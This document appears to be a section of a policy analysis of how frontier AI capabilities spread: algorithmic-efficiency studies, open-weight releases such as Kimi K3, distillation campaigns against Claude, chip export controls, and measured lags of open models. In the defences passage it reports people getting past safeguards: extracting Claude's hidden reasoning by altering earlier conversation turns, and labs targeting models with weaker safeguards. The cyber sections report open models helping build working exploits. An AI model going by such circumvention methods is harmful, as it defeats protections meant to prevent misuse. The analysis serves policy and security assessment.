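The calculations so far assume that every actor gains equally from better methods. Two MIT studies give reasons to doubt this, although their findings differ on where the gains are largest.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, the innovations they tested made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer. After adding other studies' estimates for gains they hadn't tested, they got a total efficiency gain of less than 100x at small scale, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000x for 2012 to 2023.

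Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the size of the training run. In their experiments, Transformers improved faster than LSTMs as compute grew, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 respectively. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers therefore saved 7.9x in compute at a modest target for loss, 29x at a stricter one and about 77x when extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017. At 2023 levels, switching to an early Transformer would have saved 352x. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, would have saved another 3.7x. These two changes accounted for 88% of the total saving of 3,360x, measured on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from better algorithms than those with small budgets.

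The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The largest models in the study had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extends the trend to runs with tens of thousands of times as much compute. If the difference between the exponents changes by a quarter in either direction, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data. A rival cannot repeat the largest gain, since its models will already be Transformers. Measured against ordinary Transformers instead of LSTMs, the same series of models shows a single twofold gain and no growth afterward.

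The result is consistent with Josephson's guess about past progress, but its implications for a hedger are less obvious. An innovation that works best at large scale does little for a small group's own models. It also cuts the cost of the most demanding capabilities more than the cost of simple ones. If the danger threshold is high, such innovations most help rivals that could already almost afford to reach it.

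Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used existing models instead of experiments. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimated the training compute of each, and fitted its MMLU-Pro score y to

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε.

Here C is the model's actual training compute, δ depends on when the model came out, ν depends on who made it, and ε is what remains. An effect of size δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). With β at 0.789 and δ at 0.692 for the latest period, the shared gain since the first period is 7.5x.

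Differences between developers were larger. Nvidia was about 61 times as efficient as the typical small developer, Microsoft was just behind, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. At the frontier, by contrast, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country can stay ahead for long without better access to compute.

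Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach a modest score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell sharply. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached that score shrank by a factor of 50. With small developers included, it shrank by a factor of nearly 8,000, though the source doesn't give the underlying figures for this result.

The 7.5x gain depends on including small developers. For the ten major developers alone, the same calculation gives about 2.2x, with enough uncertainty that there may have been no gain. In the full data, the shared gain appears entirely between the first and second of the three periods. The study leaves out reasoning models, where much of the later progress took place, so this pattern doesn't mean that methods stopped improving.

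The compute figures also have problems. Those for several of the largest closed models are outside estimates, though the main results held when Mertens and colleagues excluded them. The 770 models from one public leaderboard derive from only 211 base models, so a "small developer" may have done little more than fine-tune somebody else's model. The figure for a model that learned from a larger one also includes only its own training compute. Part of the measured efficiency, including the 8,000x, may therefore reflect another developer's computation.

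The two studies differ partly because they measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from better designs in models trained from scratch, and found little gain in small runs. Mertens and colleagues also included gains from better data, fine-tuning and learning from larger models, which can make a small model look very efficient. Small developers can thus improve quickly at modest tasks, but much of the improvement may depend on larger developers' earlier work.

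### Whose latency falls fastest

The formula from the previous section gives a rough comparison for a capability at today's frontier. R is again the factor by which a rival's budget is too small. For the firm below the frontier, R is MiniMax's value, and the other two values are invented. The comparison assumes that chips improve 1.49x a year and budgets stay constant.

| Rival | R | Wait if methods improve 6x a year | Wait if methods improve 3x a year |
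|---|---|---|---|
| Near-peer | 3 | 6 months | 9 months |
| Firm below the frontier | 35 | 19 months | 28 months |
| Small group | 10,000 | 50 months | 74 months |

The near-peer catches up first, so it limits the hedger's head start. It already trains at large scale and can use innovations that help at that scale. But its latency can't fall much further, because at the faster rate it could afford the system in six months anyway.

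At a steady rate of progress, each rival's wait shortens by one month every month. It shortens faster only if the rival's budget grows or its methods improve faster than the general rate. Firms below the frontier have the most to gain from such changes. If the firm in the table learned enough from others to become five times as efficient, its wait at the faster rate would fall from 19 months to 11. If it tripled its budget every year instead, it would wait 13 months. The 61x difference that Mertens and colleagues found would eliminate the wait, but they measured it mostly on smaller models, and the gain for a frontier system would probably be much smaller. A hedger that watches only its closest competitor could therefore miss the rival that is catching up fastest.

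Small groups come last if they have to train the system themselves. Even with a fivefold gain in efficiency, the small group in the table would still wait 42 months, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it would benefit less than the others from methods that need large scale. Its latency could fall the fastest if the capability were modest, or if someone else released a model that had already crossed the threshold.

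## How capability spreads without training from scratch

As training costs fall, the best-funded developers can afford to reproduce a capability first, followed by those with smaller budgets. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use the model that same day, even if they couldn't have afforded to train it. The developer can't undo the release because it doesn't control the copies others have made.

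How much time a release saves a rival depends on how much expensive work is left. Suppose a fraction s of the system's original training cost remains after the download. A rival whose budget was R times too small is then only sR times too small. If methods improve by a factor of g a year and chips by a factor of h, its wait shortens by up to

ln(1/s) / (ln g + ln h)

years. The table applies this to the three rivals from the previous section, with g = 6 and h = 1.49, and assumes that the remaining work gets cheaper as quickly as the rest.

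| Rival | R | Wait without a release | Half the cost remains | A tenth remains | A hundredth remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-peer | 3 | 6 months | 2 months | none | none |
| Firm below the frontier | 35 | 19 months | 16 months | 7 months | none |
| Small group | 10,000 | 50 months | 47 months | 38 months | 25 months |

If rivals must still pay half the training cost after a release, each one's wait shortens by just under four months. If they must pay only a hundredth, the small group's wait shortens by 25 months and the near-peer's by six, which was its entire wait. Releasing a finished system ends all three rivals' waits immediately, because nothing is left to train. A hedger therefore has to consider how much training a released model still needs, as well as how capable it is.

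### What remains after the download

A rival that uses released weights still has to download and run the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a very large model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot, a developer in Beijing, opened it to customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*, a blog post from a hosting company. The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, or 4%, for any one piece of text, which reduces the computation, but the hardware still has to hold all of them. A user's post on Moonshot's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives the size of the files as about 1.56 terabytes, which would take three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

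A rival first needs chips. The vLLM project, which makes a free program for running models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of AMD's MI350X or MI355X chips in its setup guide, *Kimi K3*, and for several machines to serve heavy traffic. Kargwal reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient use. If each chip costs $6 an hour, twice the highest rate that Denain and Wu used for rented GPUs, eight chips would cost $48 an hour and 64 about $3.4 million a year. Many companies and almost any government could afford that.

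K3 needs less further training than a base model would, because Moonshot has already trained it for long tasks. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, Moonshot reports a score of 42 for K3, 39 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 35 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable's score may be too low, because it fell back to another model on 35% of the tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable leads K3 by 66 to 58. With the right software, K3 can already pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. It may lack the specific dangerous skills that worry a hedger, which a rival would have to add.

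Adding skills to a model takes more memory than running it. Spheron, a company that sells access to GPUs, says that training a small set of extra parameters, while leaving the originals unchanged, takes about 1.5 times as much memory as running the model, and retraining the whole model takes about four times as much. Spheron estimates that running K3 in the usual 16-bit format, rather than the compressed one Moonshot released, takes about 6,060 gigabytes. Full retraining would need about 85 chips with 288 gigabytes each, and training only the extra parameters would need about 32. These figures cover only memory, and the length and cost of the training depend on the skill.

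The supporting software is hardly an obstacle, because K3 does about as well with other agent programs as with Moonshot's own, Kimi Code. On a programming test called DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with another developer's program. On one of Moonshot's own tests, it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code (73.7) than with Kimi Code (72.9).

Running K3 also takes expertise. The vLLM guide lists driver versions and network settings that operators must get right. It also warns that K3 sometimes formats tool requests in a way that its own software can't read, so operators should check each request and retry if necessary. Engineers used to large clusters could probably have K3 running within weeks. A group without such engineers could use K3 through Moonshot's apps or paid service, where Kargwal advises most teams to start, but Moonshot could then cut off the group's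 access.

A rival that already has chips and engineers might therefore go from downloading the weights to running a working agent in weeks or a few months. Building a successor would take longer. The weights don't come with the training data or a record of failed experiments, so the rival can adapt K3 but would still need most of a leading developer's resources to go far beyond it. Without those resources, it has to wait for the next release.

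### The price of running a model

Many actors can't afford to run a large model when it is released, but more can each year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given capability falls 5 to 10x a year. If that continues, a job that costs $10,000 in computing today would cost $1,000 to $2,000 next year and $100 to $400 the year after. An actor with a hundredth of the money needed to run a system at a given scale would be able to afford it in two to three years.

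Part of this fall comes from cheaper chips and more efficient software, which also help people who keep using old weights. Another part comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones, but an actor has to switch models to benefit from those. In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims it performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is true, an operator could get roughly K3's performance with about a quarter of the memory.

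### How distillation works

A rival without access to a model's weights can still learn from its answers. It first collects prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as programming tasks. It sends them to a stronger model, the *teacher*, and records the answers, along with any reasoning that the teacher shows. It then throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. Finally it trains its own model, the *student*, to make the remaining answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the words y₁ to y_T, training reduces

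−Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each word after seeing the prompt and the words before it. The sum is zero if the student would have written exactly the same answer with certainty.

Distillation is cheaper than reinforcement learning from scratch, in which a model may fail many times before it finds a solution worth learning from, because someone else has already paid for that search. The student must still be capable enough to use the teacher's answers, and it learns only what the prompts draw out of the teacher.

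Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about copying other companies' models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, mostly to copy their abilities in programming, tool use and multi-step reasoning. It attributed the campaigns to the three firms "with high confidence", citing IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't easily check its claims. OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security.

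None of the three firms had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) reported much larger numbers, but the two sets of figures cover different periods, and Anthropic may also have become better at spotting such traffic.

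| Firm | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given |

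The companies did not use all of these exchanges as examples for a student model to imitate. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' output.

### How much distillation contributes

In February, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This claim helps the company's case for export controls on chips, because the advances would otherwise suggest that the controls aren't working. In September, Anthropic added that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the developers had collected, but it gave no figures.

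Moonshot says that K3's new design makes it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2. This is compatible with Anthropic's allegation, because a better design mainly saves computation in pre-training, while distillation mainly helps in the later stages.

Outside evidence supports the view that copying is common but provides less information about how much it helps. Reuters journalists reviewed over 300 research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on answers from American ones, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Researchers quoted in The Stack's *Stolen valor* suspect that some open-weight models learned from the hidden reasoning of closed ones, but one of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, stressed that they had no proof.

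*미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a report by the Korean broadcaster SBS, cites an unnamed source who described an internal DeepSeek estimate of how much the firm relies on distillation. The estimate put DeepSeek three to six months behind the best American model and projected that a complete block on distillation would widen the gap to nine months. By that estimate, distillation keeps DeepSeek three to six months closer to the best American model than it would otherwise be. The estimate is third-hand, but DeepSeek had no obvious reason to exaggerate it internally.

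Lambert (2026), who helps build open models, thinks in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that constant distillation probably explains much of how open-weight models have kept up. He expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher. But Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and that Z.ai had it write tasks and test solutions, which suggests that followers can use a teacher for reinforcement learning too.

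Distillation can also spread skills that nobody set out to copy. Anthropic says that in its experiments, models trained on a stronger model's answers became better at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, even when the answers contained little about those subjects, but did not acquire the stronger model's safeguards.

A hedger has some protection from distillation, because rivals can't train on the answers of a system that the hedger hasn't deployed. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But the hedger's rivals can still distil any strong model that another company sells.

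### Stolen weights and borrowed methods

Stealing weights has the same effect as releasing them, but only for the thief and anyone the thief shares them with. The hedger would also find a theft harder to respond to than a public release, because the victim may not notice it for months. The hedger's own preparations add to this risk, since any weights it keeps ready so that it can act quickly would save a thief even more time than they save the hedger. It could reduce the danger by leaving the last stage of training undone, but that would increase its own latency.

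Published research and staff who change jobs spread methods rather than finished models. A rival still has to carry out its own training run, but the methods make it cheaper. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that employees will discuss their companies' latest secrets with friends after work. He also describes developers in China openly building on each other's published work, which he thinks lets good ideas spread faster.

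### Export controls and rented computing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap. It requires a licence for using a data centre outside the United States to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. The rule also restricts shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Some operators that already supplied this much computing power need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

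Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign access. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed people and were made within weeks of the rule. Z.ai was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

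Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that defences against distillation are likely to take effect first, because they interfere with the later stages of training behind intermediate releases. Limits on rented computing should mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

Chinese chips could eventually replace some of the lost computing power, though Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek and Z.ai have since worked with Huawei on new systems, and the head of Alibaba said in November 2026 that domestic chips would support all of the company's training. But SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, still can't buy the best equipment, which limits supply.

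The chips are also far behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. At the low precision often used for running models, the Huawei chip performs 2 quadrillion operations a second and the Nvidia chip performs 50 quadrillion. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the performance gap to widen at first, but thinks the switch could later leave Chinese developers less vulnerable to such restrictions. If so, a hedger that relies on chip controls gains time now but may later lose some of its influence over its rivals' latency.

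Chip controls are much less effective against a rival that downloads a model. The 64 chips recommended for K3 are fewer than a tenth of the 750 in the November rule, although newer chips presumably count for more than an H100. The Huawei chip is also closer to Rubin in memory, with 144 gigabytes to Rubin's 288. Eleven Huawei chips could hold K3's released weights, not counting working memory, but they would run the model more slowly and need compatible software.

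Controls can still affect downloads indirectly by delaying the next release. Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models, so a year's delay at Moonshot would also delay every small group waiting for its weights.

### Defences against copying

AI companies try to block distillation by looking for suspicious patterns of use, closing accounts and asking some customers to prove their identity. They also hide the model's reasoning because it is especially useful for training a student model. Claude shows only a summary of its reasoning, and the full text is encrypted. People had found they could make Claude reveal it by changing earlier parts of a conversation, so Anthropic began to reject such changes. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this restriction covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1 and three other models, but covers everyone on the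 newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Some honest customers have had to rewrite their software as a result.

Employees of Chinese AI companies say that capturing the full reasoning of the best American models is becoming almost impossible, according to SBS. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the defences had slowed the company down, so it had turned to models from Google and Meta. According to Anthropic, staff at Z.ai similarly gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One company's defences therefore protect a head start only to the extent that its competitors also protect models of similar ability.

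In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) argued in July that government action would have little effect. He described distillation as a by-product of a large grey market in which resellers sell American AI to Chinese students, programmers and companies for 70 to 90% below the official price. The resellers also record customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers, who can then get training data without contacting the American company. The delays reported in November suggest that Uren was too pessimistic about technical defences. His argument about the grey market still holds, because its ordinary customers would keep it going even if AI developers stopped buying the conversations.

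Developers can also keep their weights private, but this helps a hedger only if every developer with a comparable model does the same. Lambert notes that by early 2026 Chinese models had replaced Meta's Llama as the leading open-weight models, so a change of policy at one company may only change who publishes the best weights. Some Chinese developers are also becoming more selective about what they release. Alibaba, which has released many of its Qwen models, offers the larger Qwen 4 only as a paid service. But smaller Western companies such as Thinking Machines Lab have begun to publish competitive small models.

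### The case for releasing weights

People who defend computer systems have good reason to want models they can run themselves. Moonshot's tests included 80 programming tasks, some related to cybersecurity. Fable 5 refused one task and fell back to another model on 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards stopped it on 10. A security team testing its own network may find that a closed model refuses to help, while an attacker who has downloaded K3 does not face that restriction. Keeping weights private would slow the attacker but would also leave the defender dependent on what an AI company allows.

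Access to closed models can also disappear suddenly. In mid-2026 the US government briefly placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which, according to Uren, effectively stopped everyone from using them. A hospital or a foreign government that depends on an American model takes this risk. It also can't be sure where its data goes. If Anthropic's account is right, customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek unknowingly had confidential documents and live passwords sent to a foreign company. Anyone running the weights on their own machines would have avoided this.

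Lambert makes a broader case for openness. Researchers in both the United States and China used Llama for their experiments when it was the best open model, and later switched to Qwen. He also expects most countries will need open models to begin developing their own AI. Much of the research on open models could help people understand and control autonomous systems, which would also benefit a hedger.

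These arguments are weaker for a model that has just crossed a danger threshold. Defenders may need months to fix the flaws such a model can find, while attackers can use it as soon as they have it running. A developer could reduce the problem by giving defenders access before publishing the weights. The public had access to K3 for only eleven days before its weights came out.

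## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Released weights help a rival more if the models perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. In most measurements from 2025 and 2026, open-weight models were three to seven months behind. These measurements use different methods, and the choice of method can double the estimated gap.

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's release.

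The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If nobody published a better model between then and the release of its successor, K3.1 Pro, the lag reached 194 days just before that release and then fell to 64. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model available, and it was 93 days behind. In general, if a new leading open-weight model appears every m months and each is L months behind on release, the lag averages L + m/2 months. Release-day figures are therefore lower than the average, and a hedger that wants to know what rivals can download on an ordinary day should use the average.

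The capability gap is the difference in score on a single date. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, so the gap was 31 points. The gap can be small even when the lag is long, if the leaders have barely improved. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 on tests typical of the period, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, scored 95.5. When the leaders improve quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap. The lag matters more to a hedger that fears a fixed threshold, because it shows how soon a capability becomes available to download.

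Both measures count only closed models that companies have released. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months (218 days) after it finished training the model. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos, which they assume was in mid-February 2026, and the release of Fable. Lags counted from the end of the closed models' training would be several months longer.

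### General capability

Epoch AI has twice measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, it found an average lag of 3 months since January 2023 and an average gap of about 7 points. In May 2026, it found a lag of 4 months and a gap of 8 points for the year to date. This is weak evidence that the lag is growing, since the first average covers almost three years and the second only five months.

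For the May figure, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, then looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by repeatedly resampling its test scores at random and recalculating the index. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

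This rule favors open-weight models when scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but its uncertainty range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six months is probably closer to a central estimate, while four is a cautious figure for someone worried about rivals catching up. Epoch AI also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, and this also suggests that four months is a low estimate.

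### Agentic work

Cloutier and colleagues started from a closed model and asked how long open-weight developers took to pass it. They divided the history of language models into three eras and used different tests for each. For the current, agentic era, they chose four tests of programming, web research and customer service. They ran most of the tests themselves and set up the open-weight models as users would have at release.

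Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on these tests after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Catching up took 8.5 months in the preceding era, when developers competed on reasoning. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

That conclusion depends on which model starts each era. They start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell from 8.5 months to 6, which is well short of halving. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend, so the individual times are more useful than the pattern. Epoch AI's index also puts K2.6 slightly ahead of Opus 4.5 and behind GPT-5.2, so the result doesn't depend only on the choice of four tests.

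An open-weight model can catch up with one closed model and still trail the frontier. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Moonshot released K2.6. The method also leaves out closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet, and these may have longer leads than the ones already overtaken.

A second agentic estimate comes from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted trend lines in September 2026 to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. It found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, and estimated that closed models could handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours.

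Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. The report's trend lines also show task length doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. No other measurement suggests this, so the doubling times are probably less reliable than the estimated lag of 4.4 months. That estimate is still close to the 4.8 to 6 months that Cloutier and colleagues found with different tests.

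### Cyberattack

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills in July 2026. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was the strongest open-weight model. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long series of steps, it was only about as good as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. The 7-month lag on the ranges matters more for autonomous AI.

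AISI reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking skill it had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before then. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

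According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI jointly tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models and couldn't complete the hardest stages. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with the attacks.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, reports that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 7 months on a separate index of cyber skills in October 2026. The best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3, therefore matched the frontier as it stood no later than mid-April. At most, it had just reached the level from which the April advances began.

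A model half a year behind can still do serious harm. Later the same month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack required one click by the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

The table collects the main figures.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
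| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter count) |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General capability, best open-weight model that day | 93 days (64 on release) |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Agentic work, time to pass Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |
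| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Agentic work, time to pass GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures disagree

The choice of tests can affect the measured lag as much as the choice of models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025. Raschka puts it 130 days (4.3 months) behind the American company OpenAI, counting from the release of o1-preview. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, R1 was still 12 points short of OpenAI's model, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May, which makes the lag 8.5 months.

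Kimi K3's performance varies widely between skills. On the agentic tests, it scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which had come out 48 days before K3's weights. On Raschka's general index, it was 95 days behind. In the joint British and American cyberattack tests, the best closed models were far ahead of it. Developers choose which skills to train for, and Moonshot may have put more work into ordinary programming than into hacking. A general index can therefore overstate or understate the lag by months for the particular capability a hedger fears.

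Even the agentic score may overstate K3's ability. Cloutier and colleagues write that they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of Anthropic's software and partly because tests are an imperfect guide to real tasks. The lag may be longer for skills that developers seldom train for. Epoch AI found open-weight models about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

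Most of these figures describe the largest open-weight models, and the lag is greater for models that run on less hardware. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points lower on Artificial Analysis's main index than the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points lower. Both differences are much larger than the 3 points that then separated the best open-weight model from the best closed one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. A small group that neither owns a cluster nor can rent one is therefore further behind than the figures for the largest models suggest.

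### Public tests and faulty hosting

Many of these comparisons use public tests, whose questions anyone can read. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because the developers of open models train more aggressively for the public ones. Across seventeen tests, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones, which suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

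Similarly, when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in October 2026, the best model from an open-weight developer went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, programming, science and general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of the weight, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report.

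Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. The best downloadable models scored 32, so the actual gap between open and closed models was 26 points. It fell to 12 a week later, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which its customers could already use.

Private questions don't explain the whole increase from 3 to 12 points. Artificial Analysis also gave agentic tasks more weight, and a point on the new scale isn't equivalent to a point on the old one. Results also vary widely between tests. K3.1 Pro scored 37% on a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, but it beat every closed model on a test of command-line work, with 67%. On a test of whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon but behind Opus 5.5. The best open-weight models therefore seem to be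 close to the frontier in agentic programming, even on the stricter index, and they trail mostly in science and specialised knowledge.

Private tests may also overstate the lag. Some closed developers have had access to test questions that others haven't, as OpenAI did with problems from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. To keep their questions secret, testers may also run a Chinese model through an outside hosting company instead of the developer's own service, and some hosts run models badly.

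In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured how hosting affects a model's scores by comparing hosting companies with its own reference installation of the same weights. On a set of difficult science questions, the worst hosts of GLM-5.2 got half the reference score or less because they cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored 22% on a test of using software tools, while the reference installation scored 37%. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. A tester that picked a bad host could therefore report a lag caused mostly by the host rather than the model.

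These biases probably don't double the lag for agentic and cyber skills. Mozilla estimates a lag of only 4.4 months from METR's tasks, even though METR keeps them private. AISI's longest estimate is 7 months, and it uses its own cyber tasks, which developers would find harder to practise on than a public test. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for the skills that matter most to autonomous AI, with the upper end more likely for long attacks.

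### Whether the lag is growing

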